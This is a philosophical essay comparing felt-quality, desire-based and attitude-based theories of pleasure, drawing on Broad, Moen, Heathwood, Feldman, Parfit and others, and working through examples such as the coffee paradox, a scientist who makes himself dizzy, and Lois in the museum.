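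The philosopher C. D. Broad had proposed something similar in *Five Types of Ethical Theory* (1930). Broad thought that people are perfectly familiar with a quality called hedonic tone, although they can't define it, and that it has two forms, pleasantness and unpleasantness. It can belong to emotions as well as bodily feelings, so remorse is as much an unpleasant experience as toothache, and hope is as much a pleasure as the smell of a rose. Any experience with hedonic tone also has other qualities. Broad therefore objected to treating pleasures and pains as a special kind of mental event, which he compared to dividing human beings into "men, women, and blondes".

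The psychologist Karl Duncker reached a similar conclusion in 1941 by asking what causes the pleasure of drinking wine. He thought that the wine and the act of drinking cause the pleasure, but that the experience of drinking does not, because that experience is the pleasure. He held that pleasantness is a tone that pervades the taste, and that it cannot occur without some particular experience, just as loudness cannot occur without a sound.

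If Broad and Duncker are right, the objections to split experience theory no longer apply. The unpleasantness of a jammed finger is in the finger because the feeling there has the tone. Enjoying something doesn't distract people from it, any more than the loudness of a sound distracts them from the sound. Chocolate can be pleasant while a pinch is painful because each experience has its own tone. Dimensionalism also explains why people have no special sense organ for pleasure, which puzzled James Mill. They get pleasure through their eyes, ears and skin because the experiences each of these provides can vary in tone.

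Euphoria is harder to explain if a tone always belongs to some other feeling, because Bramble can't find another feeling in euphoria for it to belong to. But euphoric people often describe lightness, energy or racing thoughts, so the experience may include more than he allows. Labukt mentions a possible compromise, on which some hedonic tones are mere aspects of other states and others exist more independently.

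Moen uses dimensionalism to explain what he calls the coffee paradox. Coffee tends to taste bad to children and good to adults, although its taste seems to stay the same. If hedonic tone isn't part of the flavour, the tone can change while the flavour stays the same. The same explanation works for Heathwood's wine taster. It is less clear whether every kind of experience can change in tone. Broad asked whether there could be minds whose toothaches were pleasant but otherwise felt exactly like ours. Duncker thought that any kind of experience could be pleasant, while Moen doubts this for the feeling of being burned. Moen doesn't need to settle the matter, since his explanation of the coffee paradox requires only that some experiences can change in tone.

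Moen also leaves open whether every experience has a place on the dimension. John Searle thought so, because one can always ask whether an experience was enjoyable. Moen isn't sure how an experience at the zero point would differ from one that isn't on the scale at all. His doubt is reasonable, since most people have no idea whether seeing a blue dot is neutral for them or not something that could be pleasant or unpleasant.

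Moen also offers an evolutionary argument, which he calls speculative. Consciousness could have evolved only if it helped organisms survive and reproduce, and it could help only by guiding what they did. To do that, experiences would need "a certain valence or a pro/con attitude" from the start, where valence means how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. The word "or" weakens the argument, because an attitude theorist can accept all of it and say that the attitude evolved.

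A similar worry applies to dimensionalism as a solution to the heterogeneity problem. Moen criticises Smuts for offering a restatement instead of an explanation. Moen says more than Smuts about how pleasures are related to one another and to unpleasant experiences, but he doesn't say what varies along the dimension beyond how pleasant or unpleasant experiences are. People who find no felt likeness between a bath and a beer can agree that both lie on the positive side of a scale and add that it is a scale of liking. Moen does show that pleasures can vary greatly and still share a felt quality, which matters because many philosophers have inferred from the variety that they don't.

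### Whether feelings can have opposites

Dimensionalism is most useful against an objection unrelated to the variety of pleasures. Heathwood asks what could make pleasantness and unpleasantness opposites if they are just two ways that experiences feel, given that a piano note and a banjo note are not opposites.

The desire account offers a simple explanation of why pleasantness and unpleasantness are opposites. It explains unpleasantness in terms of aversion, and Heathwood takes an aversion to something to be a desire that it not be so. The opposition is then just the familiar one between a proposition and its negation.

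Klocksiem (2010), in *Pleasure, Desire and Oppositeness*, argues that this is the wrong kind of opposition. Someone who is averse to having a cold thereby desires not to have one, but someone who suffers from having a cold doesn't thereby enjoy not having one. Most healthy people are indifferent to not having a cold, although in Klocksiem's view they have exactly what they want. Likewise, a person may enjoy the taste of a sip of beer without being pained by its absence. An aversion to something is always a desire for its negation, whereas there is room for indifference between pleasure and unpleasantness.

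This is a good point about being pleased or pained that something is the case, but it is less effective against Heathwood's account, which concerns sensory pleasure. Not having a cold isn't a sensation, so he doesn't have to say that it is a pleasant one. He can also allow for indifference, because a person may neither want a sensation to be occurring nor want it not to be. His explanation works best, though, when the two attitudes concern the same sensation. Wanting the taste of a peach and wanting not to feel sick aren't related as a proposition and its negation. To explain why the taste and the nausea are opposites, he must say that the person favours one and disfavours the other, and assume that favouring and disfavouring are opposites.

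Klocksiem's own explanation is that pleasure is good and pain, by which he means unpleasantness of all kinds, is bad. Good and bad are clearly opposites, but something can also be neutral. Being sick is bad, for example, but not being sick may be neutral rather than good.

One might object that knowledge, if it is worth having for its own sake, is also good but isn't the opposite of pain. Klocksiem replies that opposites must also be alike in most other respects. Pleasure and pain are both closely connected with motivation and behaviour and serve a similar evolutionary purpose, while knowledge has to do with belief and justification. He accepts that pleasure and pain wouldn't be opposites if nothing had any value, but this doesn't trouble him because he thinks it is necessarily true that some things have value.

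The opposition between pleasure and displeasure should probably hold even if nothing is good or bad. Someone who came to believe this would still find nausea and comfort opposed in some way, and would be surprised to learn that the new belief ruled this out. Klocksiem also isn't quite an ally of the felt-quality account, because he suspects that purely sensory views of pleasure don't fit the facts. But felt-quality theorists can take from him the point that the desire account isn't the only way to explain the opposition.

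Moen's view explains more directly why pleasantness and unpleasantness are opposites, since it places them in opposite directions from a neutral point. Klocksiem grants that hot and cold are opposites, as are black and white, so some felt qualities do have opposites. He thinks that pleasures and pains are too varied for so simple an account, but that is the heterogeneity problem again, and someone who accepts a common dimension already has an answer to it. Heathwood could still ask why pleasantness and unpleasantness should lie on one dimension when a piano note and a banjo note don't form a pair of this kind. The best answer is probably that people can follow an experience as it passes gradually from pleasant through neutral to unpleasant, as in the bread example, and that nothing like this happens between the two notes.

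Bain and Brady note that asking whether pleasantness and unpleasantness are opposites can mean asking whether they are contraries, which can't both be true of the same thing but can both be false of it. Massin (2014) argues in *Pleasure and Its Contraries* that pleasure has two contraries, unpleasantness and hedonic indifference. Contrariety fits dimensionalism well, because an experience can't have two positions on a scale at once. Mixed feelings may look like a counterexample, since people can be happy and sad about the same event. Massin (2018) holds in *Bitter Joys and Sweet Sorrows* that mixed feelings are possible and don't threaten the opposition. Moen's example of the chocolate and the pinched finger suggests one reason why, since the person has both pleasure and pain but no single experience is both pleasant and painful.

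A few writers deny that pleasure and pain are opposites. An essay published by the Center for Reducing Suffering argues that no property of supposedly positive experiences makes them genuine opposites of painful and uncomfortable ones. If this were right, the objection to the felt-quality account would no longer apply, but Moen's dimension would also lose its positive half. The view's defenders have to explain away the common impression that a good meal can be better than neutral and not just a relief from hunger.

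### Several pleasant qualities

All these theorists are looking for something common to how all pleasures feel. Labukt thinks there may well be such a thing, but that the felt-quality account could still hold without it. If no single hedonic tone is common to all pleasures, he says, we should conclude that there are several. An experience would then be pleasant if it had any of them. The tone of a warm bath might be quite unlike the tone of a good argument, and both would still be pleasant because of how they feel.

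Labukt adds that many actual pleasures presumably contain more than one of these tones. A dinner with friends, for example, may combine the tone of good food with those of affection and amusement. Such mixing would help explain why the tones are so hard to tell apart by introspection. This explanation resembles Bramble's account of why people can't find his distinctive feeling, and it is open to the same complaint.

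Broad had already considered differences among pleasant qualities as a way to make sense of John Stuart Mill's claim that some pleasures are higher in quality than others, and the philosopher Timothy Sprigge also argued that there are several kinds of pleasure. Sprigge stressed that this view gives hedonists a better account of variety. If there is only one kind of pleasure, eighty years of enjoying a warm bath should be as valuable as eighty years with the same amount of enjoyment from many different activities. A hedonist who recognises several kinds can at least try to argue that a balance between them is valuable in itself.

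If there are several tones, however, the felt-quality account can no longer explain why these are the pleasant ones by saying that they feel alike. In *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure*, Pallies mentions a "particularist" theory that offers no explanation, and understandably finds it unsatisfying. Labukt answers that the tones are alike in being good in themselves, whether or not anyone wants or likes them.

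That unites pleasures without making them feel alike, but it depends on a view of value that some philosophers reject. A philosopher who thinks that experiences are good for people only if those people want or like them could accept a single hedonic tone and say that it makes experiences pleasant, though not necessarily good. As Labukt acknowledges, that philosopher can't accept his pluralism. It would also be awkward for Labukt if some experiences, perhaps watching a harrowing tragedy, were good because of how they feel without being pleasant. He would then have to call such an experience a pleasure, deny that it is good in itself, or find another way to say which good feelings are pleasant.

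## Pleasure as an experience one wants to be having

A felt-quality theorist who allows several pleasant tones still has to explain what makes them all pleasant. On the desire account, it is that the person wants to be having the experience, not anything about how it feels. The man on Feldman's beach wants to be feeling the warmth on his skin and wants to be smelling the sea air, and both sensations are pleasant because he wants to be having them, even if they differ in every other way. Similarly, a scarf and a goldfish are both gifts if somebody gave them to somebody, though nobody could tell this by examining them.

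The desire account is a theory of what pleasure is, and it is compatible with people wanting all sorts of things besides pleasure. People sometimes confuse it with psychological hedonism, the claim that everyone is always after pleasure, which is about what motivates people and which psychologists could in principle test. The account also distinguishes pleasures from desires. As Heathwood explains it, the pleasure of a massage is still a sensation of pressure, which counts as a pleasure only because of the attitude the person takes towards it. If he is right, we could drop the word "pleasure" and its relatives from English without losing any expressive power, because we could state the same facts by talking about what people want.

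### Wanting an experience and wanting more of it

Philosophers who favour this approach describe the relevant desire differently. For Alston, to get pleasure is to have an experience that one would, at that moment, rather have than not have, because of how it feels and leaving aside its consequences. Thomas Carson gave a similar account in 2000, but he also sets aside the experience's preconditions. This seems sensible, because a diner who wishes he weren't eating the lobster, purely because of what he had to pay for it, may still find it delicious.

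Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, rejects what he calls "Narrow" hedonism, on which pleasure is a distinctive kind of experience. He thinks pleasures are alike in that people want them while having them, and that the more people want a pleasure, the greater it is. He makes the matching claim about pain, though only in the sense that matters for morality and rationality. Carson speaks of unpleasantness instead of pain.

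In all three versions the desire is for the present experience. Richard Brandt, in his 1979 version, instead thought that an experience is pleasant if it makes the person want it to continue. This desire is about the future, even if only the next few seconds, and the experience itself has to produce it. Sobel (2002), in *Varieties of Hedonism*, notes that Sidgwick had already found similar ideas in two of his contemporaries. Herbert Spencer described pleasure as a feeling that people try to bring into consciousness and keep there, and Alexander Bain identified pleasure and pain with motive power.

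Brandt also gave a more technical definition. Roughly, a person finds an experience pleasant if their nervous system is in a state where thinking that an action would bring the experience about would make them more inclined to do it. Sobel sees why this would appeal to behaviourists, since it makes pleasure something observers could verify, but he thinks it gets several ordinary pleasures wrong. People enjoy buying their first car, which they can't do again. Someone may enjoy visiting Graceland so thoroughly that they no longer have any wish to go there. Sobel also suspects that Brandt can't easily explain the pleasure people take in a sunny day, since they firmly believe they can't bring one about.

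The first two cases are better objections to the technical definition than to the simple idea behind it. The visitor to Graceland may not want to go back but may still want the afternoon to last. But the simple idea has trouble with other cases. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, points out that people often take pleasure in completing an onerous task but rarely want that to continue or to start another one. David Perry wrote in 1967 of passing a garden by chance and enjoying the scent of flowers without lingering or being at all inclined to. Heathwood accepts Perry's objection and thinks it is a problem for Brandt's view. Perry's walker can still favour the scent for the second or two it lasts, which is enough for Alston's version.

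### Building the definition

Heathwood's definition modifies Alston's idea to deal with several awkward cases. He doesn't define desire, but in his sense, to desire something is just to be for it, or to give it a mental "thumbs up". We can desire things past, present or future in this sense.

A first attempt at a definition is that a sensation is a sensory pleasure if and only if the person who has it desires that it occur. But suppose someone cleans a fresh wound with rubbing alcohol and wants to feel the sting, because they think the alcohol is working only when it stings. They get the sting, and it is very painful. They want it only as a sign that the wound won't become infected, so Heathwood can exclude the case by requiring the desire to be intrinsic, like the desire to taste the beer in his pub example.

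The next problem is timing. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, reports that he wanted some Froot Loops, a cereal he had loved as a child, but hated them when he got them because they were far too sweet. He had wanted the taste for its own sake and got it, but it wasn't pleasant. Sidgwick called this sort of disappointment a "Dead Sea apple", after a fruit that turns out to be dust and ashes. Pleasant surprises raise the opposite difficulty. While Heathwood was working on the paper, his wife unexpectedly began massaging his shoulders, and he took great pleasure in it although he hadn't been thinking about massages. In both cases, the relevant desires are the ones he has during the sensation. He stopped wanting the taste of the cereal as soon as he got it, and he wanted the feeling of the massage as soon as he noticed it.

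Even desiring a sensation while having it isn't enough for pleasure. Someone could be smelling roses without realising it, while wishing they were smelling roses. They have both the smell and an intrinsic desire for it, but they are longing for the smell rather than enjoying it.

It might help to add that people must believe they are having the sensation. Heathwood tests this with a story based on Descartes's *Meditations*. Suppose Descartes wants the taste of a piece of wax, puts it to his tongue and gets the taste, but doesn't realize it. An evil genius then makes him believe that he is having this taste. Descartes now has the sensation, an intrinsic desire for it and a true belief that he has it, but it is still tempting to say that he gets no pleasure. Heathwood admits that the case is exotic. His explanation is that Descartes's desire and belief aren't about the taste he is actually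 having.

Philosophers call a desire *de re* (Latin for "about the thing") when it is about a particular thing, and *de dicto* when it is only for there to be something that fits a description. A woman who wants to marry a doctor, any doctor, has a de dicto desire. If she wants to marry Tom, who happens to be a doctor, her desire is de re. Descartes wants there to be a waxy taste in his mouth, but he has no desire about the taste that is there, because he isn't aware of it. Heathwood holds that people can have a de re desire about a sensation only if they are directly acquainted with it. The distinction also resolves the cereal case, because an old desire for that kind of taste might last into the first mouthful without being a desire about the particular taste in that mouthful.

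The definition also has to mention times, because people can have a desire about a sensation that is already over, and because a sensation can be pleasant at first and then stop being so. The result is roughly this:

> A sensation is a sensory pleasure at time t if and only if it is occurring at t and its subject intrinsically desires, at t, that this very sensation be occurring at t.

In the account of unpleasantness, the desire is that the sensation *not* be occurring at t. Heathwood first tried this account as a definition of pain, but it would have made mild itches painful. Sidgwick had already noticed that ordinary hunger wasn't at all painful to him unless he was ill or dinner was unusually late.

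On Heathwood's account, a sensation occurs, the person becomes acquainted with it, and then, while it lasts, they form a desire to be having it. There is no pleasure until that desire forms. So there must be a moment, presumably very short, when the smell of jasmine is present but not yet pleasant. This is slightly odd, but it hardly refutes the account.

The requirement that the desire be about the sensation itself is more worrying. Heathwood thinks animals can meet it. People explain a rat's run to the trap by saying it wanted the cheese, and he sees no good reason to deny that the animals capable of pleasure are the same ones that have desires. But wanting cheese isn't wanting a taste sensation, and a rat may be interested only in the food. Heathwood could reply that favouring a sensation takes no more thought than flinching from one. That may be right, but then "desire" covers something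 much simpler than wanting to walk into a pub.

Kinakin, in *Why representationalists can't be desire theorists (and vice versa)*, raises a related problem about human beings. According to representationalism, a popular theory of consciousness, what an experience is like consists entirely in what it represents. If so, someone who tries to attend to their experience of honey will find only the honey's sweetness, never the experience. Nobody is then directly aware of a sensation in the way that Heathwood's definition requires. Kinakin considers whether it might be enough for people to believe, without such awareness, that they are getting the sensation they want, but finds it implausible that a dessert's tasting good could consist in such a belief. The case of Descartes supports this. Kinakin concludes that philosophers must choose between representationalism and the desire theory. This is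 a problem mainly for those who hold both, since a desire theorist with no stake in representationalism can simply reject it.

### Whether one can want what one has

Heathwood's definition requires people to want something they already have, and some philosophers think this is impossible. Aquinas compared it to remembering what is happening now, and Anthony Kenny cited the comparison with approval in 1963. L. W. Sumner argued in 1996 that desires are always about the future, so people can no longer want something once they have it and can enjoy it. If either view is right, nobody ever has the desire that Heathwood's definition requires, and the definition implies that there are no sensory pleasures.

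Heathwood answers with a short conversation. A man has left his dirty car outside, and it begins to rain. A friend bets that he would prefer the car to be in the garage. The man replies that he wants it right where it is, because he thinks the rain is a cheap way to get it clean. He seems to be telling the truth, so people can want what is already the case, contrary to Aquinas, and their desires can concern the present, contrary to Sumner.

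The example isn't quite as decisive as Heathwood thinks. The car won't get clean unless it stays in the rain for a while, so the man may only mean that he wants to leave it there. A case in which the future doesn't matter would be better. Suppose a woman hears that a train has crashed, and wants her brother to have been on a different one. Her desire is about the past, and he may well have been on a different train. This is enough to refute Sumner, and also Aquinas if he meant that people can't want what is in fact so.

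But perhaps Aquinas meant that people can't want what they *believe* to be so. When the woman learns that her brother took a later train, English speakers would say that she is glad he did, not that she wants him to have done so. Still, it would be strange if she stopped favouring his safety the moment she learned of it. Heathwood's more general reply is similar. He says that the dispute is mostly verbal, since people can clearly take some favourable attitude towards what they have, and he needs only one acceptable use of "desire" that applies to it.

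Carruthers would probably not accept this. He finds it "quite unclear" what it could mean to desire something that one is aware of already possessing. He thinks desires are by nature directed at the future, the past or situations that aren't actual, and so can't explain how enjoying a thing now differs from looking forward to it. Heathwood can reply that being for something that is happening now is a familiar state, whatever one calls it. That seems right, but it makes the desire account less appealing. The account is attractive partly because everyone already understands wanting from cases such as thirst and ambition, where people want what they lack. The more the attitude resembles being glad of something, the less clear it is that Heathwood has explained pleasure in terms of something other than pleasure.

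### Experiences people want but don't enjoy

Feldman imagines a scientist who studies dizziness by making himself dizzy. While he is dizzy he wants to have the feeling, and he would turn down Dramamine to stop it even if he found it thoroughly unpleasant. This is like the alcohol on the wound, because he wants the feeling only for his research. But he gradually loses interest in the research and becomes interested in dizziness for its own sake, much as misers first want money for what it buys and later want the money itself. Long after giving up the project, he still sometimes spins around to make himself dizzy. Feldman thinks the feeling may still not be a pleasure.

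Heathwood replies by imagining the scientist being questioned. The scientist agrees that he favours the feeling and must therefore be attracted to it. Because he can't give any reason for this attraction, he admits that he likes the feeling. And if he likes it, he takes pleasure in it, so the feeling is pleasant. But Feldman has no reason to grant the step from attraction to liking. People who can't stop picking at a scab are drawn to something about it, and many of them would deny that they like how it feels.

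Heathwood suspects that readers resist his conclusion because they could never enjoy dizziness themselves. He compares them to his mother, who finds spicy food literally painful. It would be silly of her to argue that the sensations he gets from a vindaloo can't be pleasant because she has had the same ones and hated them. It is certainly bizarre to find dizziness pleasant, he says, but no more bizarre than to want it for its own sake. (He may be overdoing the bizarreness. Small children spin themselves dizzy and shriek with delight.)

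The comparison shows that our own dislike of dizziness is poor evidence about whether the scientist enjoys it, but it doesn't show that he does. Everyone, including Heathwood's mother, agrees that Heathwood enjoys his vindaloo, but nobody has said that the scientist enjoys anything. Feldman tells us only what the scientist wants, and we can't infer enjoyment from that without assuming the desire account. But Feldman gives no independent reason to think that the feeling isn't pleasant, so Heathwood is probably right to call the case inconclusive.

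Sumner's example is harder to answer. Someone has pins and needles in their legs and finds the feeling interesting. They are pleased to be having it because of what it is like, but this doesn't seem to make it pleasant. Sumner used the example against Feldman's theory of sensory pleasure. Heathwood sees that it also counts against his own theory, since the person could equally *want* the feeling because of what it is like.

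He replies that this desire is extrinsic, because the person can give a reason for it that isn't circular. They want the feeling because it is interesting, and would stop wanting it if it became dull. Heathwood says it is a fallacy to infer that they want the feeling for its own sake from the fact that they want it for its own qualities. Suppose someone wants to own a copy of Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* and is holding one. The book's own features, such as the words on its pages, make it a copy. But the person wants that book only because they want some copy and this is one, so their desire for it is extrinsic.

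The trouble is that the same reasoning seems to exclude ordinary pleasures. Asked why they want to be tasting their beer, people may say that it is cold and bitter. That is a reason, and if the beer became warm and flat they would lose the desire. By analogy with the book, they want this taste only because they want a cold, bitter taste and this is one. Their desire about the particular taste is then extrinsic, and since that is the desire that the definition requires, the beer isn't pleasant. (They may also say that they want the taste because it is pleasant, which raises the larger question of whether the wanting or the pleasantness comes first.)

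Heathwood could say that people who mention the bitterness are only describing a taste they already favour directly. Finding something interesting may be different, since someone who wants an interesting sensation has the further aim of having their interest engaged. That distinction is reasonable, but his test depends on whether people can give a reason, and they can in both cases.

Smuts offers a counterexample that doesn't involve a bodily sensation. In a passage quoted in *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure*, he describes watching a tragic episode of *Scenes from a Marriage*. He wanted the whole sad experience while he was having it, not just in retrospect. If someone had stopped the film and asked him, he would have said through his tears that it was "terrific and absolutely crushing". Yet he wouldn't call the experience pleasurable in any way.

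Heathwood's definition covers only sensations, so strictly it doesn't apply to films, but a desire theorist who hopes to explain other pleasures too needs a reply to Smuts. One possible reply is that Smuts wants the experience because it is so powerful, which would make his desire extrinsic by Heathwood's test. Another is that he does enjoy the episode, in the broad sense in which people enjoy tragedies, and avoids the word "pleasurable" because it suggests fun. His apology for gushing gives this second reply some support. But he says that he got no pleasure from the episode, and a desire theorist who disagrees should have some evidence besides the fact that he wanted to be watching.

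Masochism is one of the easier cases to explain, though it may look like the most obvious counterexample because masochists want pain. Heathwood describes one sort of masochist as someone who takes pleasure in sensations that would pain many of us. A burning sensation, for example, is pleasant to this person because of their attitude towards it, as spicy food is to people who like it. Heathwood credits this explanation to the view that sensory pleasures are sensations people take pleasure in having, but he can use the explanation too because he explains taking pleasure in terms of desire and belief.

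People who want to suffer are a harder case. Heathwood imagines a man who feels so guilty about his past crimes that he intrinsically wants to be badly off, so he takes an arduous, boring and insignificant job. Heathwood asks whether the man is well off, since he is getting what he wants. Heathwood answers that the man has one fulfilled desire and a great many frustrated ones, because being bored involves wanting to be doing something else.

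A desire theorist could treat a penitent who whips himself in a similar way. The penitent wants the pain to stop but also wants to be feeling it. If he wants it only as a means to forgiveness, the pain is only unpleasant. But if he wants it for its own sake and also wants it gone, Heathwood's two definitions together imply that a single sensation is both pleasant and unpleasant. Those who think a sensation can't be both must reject this. Heathwood might instead say that nobody has both desires about the same sensation, though it isn't obvious why they couldn't.

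### Whether the account is safe by definition

It may seem that nothing could count against the desire account, because whenever someone appears to want an experience without enjoying it, Heathwood can say either that the desire is extrinsic or that the person does enjoy the experience.

Heathwood discusses a complaint of this kind about unpleasantness, that his definition of it is true by stipulation. He answers that "unpleasant" is an ordinary word, and that one could refute the definition by finding a sensation that is clearly unpleasant to someone who has no intrinsic aversion to it. He could say the same about pleasure. Whether people can give a reason for a desire is also a separate question from whether they are enjoying anything, so the test for intrinsic desire could in principle give the wrong answer, but it isn't clear that Heathwood would ever accept that it had. The scientist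 passes the test because he can't say why he wants to be dizzy, and Heathwood concludes that dizziness must be pleasant to him.

The same issue comes up when Heathwood extends the account to being pleased that something is so. He proposes that to be intrinsically pleased about something is to desire it intrinsically while believing it to be true. He requires belief instead of truth because people can be pleased about something false, as Al Gore was when he thought for a time that he had won the election, and they aren't pleased when a wish comes true without their knowledge. The desire has to be intrinsic because Heathwood wants to floss his teeth and knows when he is flossing, but takes no pleasure in it.

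Feldman's story about Lois, which he told as an objection to Wayne Davis's theory of happiness, is also a problem for this proposal. Lois is taking some children round a museum when she overhears visitors saying how horrible it would be if one of the dinosaurs ate them. She agrees. She wants no dinosaur to eat her and is quite sure that none will, yet she feels no joy or relief, and her mood stays neutral. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, accepts that such desires can be intrinsic, and adds that hers is very strong in one sense, because she would choose to fulfil it ahead of almost anything else she wants that day. So Lois has the desire and believes it is fulfilled, but she isn't pleased in any sense that involves feeling good.

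Heathwood responds by distinguishing two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, so anyone who does something voluntarily must have wanted to do it. In the other sense, people want only what genuinely attracts them. He borrows an example from Justin Gosling, in which a man longs to go out and smell the country flowers but instead goes, with a sinking heart, to sit with a depressed acquaintance. The man most wanted to make the visit in the behavioural sense, but in the other sense he didn't want to make it at all.

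The paper is about well-being, and Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction is relevant to it. But the distinction would help the desire account of pleasure as well. Lois's calm preference needn't involve any attraction. Nor need the condition of a man described by Warren Quinn, who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees and can find no reason to do so. Parfit imagines an addict who wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful to take, and a desire theorist could treat that desire in the same way. (Research on wanting without liking in the brain bears on how far real addiction resembles this.)

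However, Heathwood explains genuine attraction partly by saying that people who have it tend to view its object "with pleasure or gusto". If that is part of what attraction is, then explaining pleasure by attraction is circular. He says that he isn't offering strict definitions, so he may be using the phrase only to indicate which attitude he means. In that case the account isn't circular, but readers still have to identify the attitude largely by its connection with enjoyment.

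The later paper also makes the case of the pins and needles more difficult. In it, Heathwood begins to doubt whether a theory of well-being should count only intrinsic desires. A father may want to see A's on his son's report card merely as a means to something else, and it still seems good for him when he sees them. Heathwood believes that counting only genuine attraction can achieve what philosophers had hoped to achieve by counting only intrinsic desires. But he associates genuine attraction with interest and excitement, and someone fascinated by pins and needles is very interested in them. If a desire theorist also replaced intrinsic desire with genuine attraction in the account of pleasure, fascination would apparently be enough to make pins and needles pleasant. Requiring both would avoid that result but keep the test that threatens to exclude the taste of beer.

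So the account isn't true by definition, and a felt-quality theorist can still deny that any attitude makes experiences pleasant. But the attitude that fits all these cases is one people have towards what they are already getting, usually with some enthusiasm, and in ordinary English that is closer to enjoying something than to wanting it.

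## Pleasure as an attitude of its own kind

If the attitude that makes experiences pleasant is closer to enjoying than to wanting, a theorist could stop explaining it in terms of desire. Feldman does this in *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004). He treats taking pleasure in something as a basic attitude, like believing something, and uses it to explain every other kind of pleasure.

The objects of this attitude are states of affairs, such as its having stopped raining or one's team having won. Feldman describes it mainly through near-synonyms: people take pleasure in a state of affairs if they enjoy it, are pleased about it, are glad that it is happening or are delighted by it. The attitude can be more or less intense, but it need not involve any feeling. Fanciullo, in *Unconscious Pleasure as Dispositional Pleasure*, sets out how Feldman gets from there to bodily pleasures. The result is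 roughly this:

> A sensation is a sensory pleasure at a time if and only if the person who has it takes intrinsic pleasure, at that time, in the fact that they are having it.

As in Heathwood's definition, "intrinsic" excludes cases like the sting of alcohol on a wound. The man on Feldman's beach takes pleasure in feeling the warmth and in smelling the sea air, both for their own sake, and the two sensations need not have anything else in common. Nothing in the warmth itself makes it a pleasure, since someone else could have the same sensation and take no pleasure in it.

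Feldman treats the supporter's satisfaction as a central example of pleasure and the massage as a more distant one, though most people would probably do the opposite. This allows him to find pleasure in lives with hardly any pleasant sensations. As the review of *Pleasure and the Good Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, someone with Stoic tastes can have plenty of pleasure on this view by taking pleasure in living without sensory pleasure. Epicurus's highest pleasure, freedom from pain and disturbance, looks more like an absence than a pleasure, and Feldman interprets it as the pleasure people take in being free of pain.

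Feldman also holds that people can take pleasure only in what they believe is true. Someone who is pleased to be cutting tenons (projecting ends that fit into slots) must believe that they are cutting them, though they needn't be consciously thinking about it. Desire doesn't require such a belief, since a supporter can want the team to have won while believing that it lost. Heathwood therefore analyses being pleased as a desire together with a belief, whereas Feldman treats it as basic.

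This lets Feldman avoid several of Heathwood's difficulties. No one denies that people can be pleased about something they already have. Lois, in the museum, wants not to be eaten by a dinosaur and believes she won't be, but Feldman doesn't have to say that she takes pleasure in this. And his scientist can go on wanting to be dizzy without enjoying the dizziness.

This leaves Feldman with less to say about what the attitude is. He rejected Locke's distinctive feeling of pleasure because he couldn't find it when he compared sunbathing with drinking beer. But someone who compares a massage with good news may not find a common attitude either, and *Pleasure* expresses doubt that replacing a distinctive feeling with a distinctive attitude helps to explain what unites pleasures. The comparison with belief partly answers this, since few philosophers doubt that believing is a single attitude just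 because they can't detect a feeling of belief. However, belief has a recognisable role in reasoning and action whatever its content. Feldman would have to describe a similar role for taking pleasure, preferably without mentioning desire.

### Parfit's hedonic liking

Parfit explained pleasure in terms of desire in the 1980s, but later explained it in terms of what he called "hedonic liking". In *On What Matters* (2011), he held that a sensation is pleasant or unpleasant because the person having it likes or dislikes it at the time. For example, some people enjoy the feel of velvet and others can't bear it.

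Parfit thought it was a mistake to confuse this liking with desire. People can want things that are in the future or merely possible, and those desires may or may not be fulfilled. In Parfit's sense, they can like a sensation only while they are having it, and later events can't fulfil or disappoint that liking. He also thought that people can have reasons for their desires but not for these likings, so someone who hates the feel of velvet is neither right nor wrong. A person in pain usually dislikes the sensation and also wants it to stop, but on Parfit's view these are two separate responses.

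Parfit's liking is a response to a sensation, while Feldman's attitude concerns the *fact* that one is having it. Liking therefore seems to require less thought, but it doesn't cover the supporter's pleasure at the win. According to *Pleasure*, some writers use "liking" for a state of pleasure itself, and others use it for an attitude, such as desire, that they think makes experiences pleasant. Parfit denies that liking is a desire, so a felt-quality theorist may fairly ask how liking the feel of velvet differs from its feeling good.

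### Pleasure without feeling

The same question is more pressing for Feldman, because he says that we can take pleasure in something without any feeling at all. Daniel Haybron complains that this seems to "take the fun out of pleasure". *Clearing our Minds for Hedonic Phenomenalism* (Buscicchi and van der Deijl, 2023) quotes an example from Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer. A newspaper reader is pleased to learn that fewer children have died of malaria because aid agencies have distributed bednets, but has no warm glow or cheerful feelings. If the news doesn't improve the reader's state of consciousness in any way, de Lazari-Radek and Singer can't see why it should count towards the reader's happiness.

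Feldman could answer that this reader merely approves of the news, which falls short of taking pleasure in it. But the obvious difference is that pleasure feels good. If he can't appeal to feeling, he needs another way to tell pleasure from approval, and it is hard to think of one that doesn't involve desire or behaviour. His theory also seems to allow hedonic inversion, in which two people's experiences feel exactly alike even though one has pleasure and the other misery.

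Elinor Mason argues in *The Nature of Pleasure* (2007) that pleasure without any feel is implausible. She suggests that Feldman could say the attitude has its own feel and keep the other advantages of his theory. This feel would distinguish the delighted newspaper reader from the merely approving one. But all pleasures would then share a feeling, and Feldman turned to attitudes because he couldn't find any such feeling.

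### Infants, animals and a ride with a friend

A baby seems to enjoy feeding, and a puppy seems to enjoy rushing about. On Feldman's theory, each must believe that it is having certain sensations and take pleasure in that fact. *Pleasure* raises the objection that this requires an ability to represent things, or to think about oneself, that babies and puppies may lack. Even adults may not use these abilities when they enjoy dozing in a warm bath.

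Heathwood has a similar problem with the rat that wants cheese, and can reply that favouring a sensation takes hardly any thought. Feldman can likewise reply that belief takes hardly any thought, and a puppy does in some sense believe that its bowl is full. But that belief is about the bowl, not about the puppy's own experience. It would be simpler to say that the puppy takes pleasure in the sensations or in the running, and not in a fact about them. Feldman allows this in a 2001 encyclopedia article, where the objects of pleasure include sensations and activities as well as facts.

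In 1967, Elizabeth Anscombe gave another reason for this change. She pointed out that enjoying riding with someone differs from enjoying the reflection that one is riding with them, since either can occur without the other. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adapts the example to someone who doesn't enjoy exercising but is pleased, while exercising, that they are doing it. If enjoying exercise were the same as taking pleasure in the fact that one is exercising, this person would both have and lack the same attitude towards the same fact.

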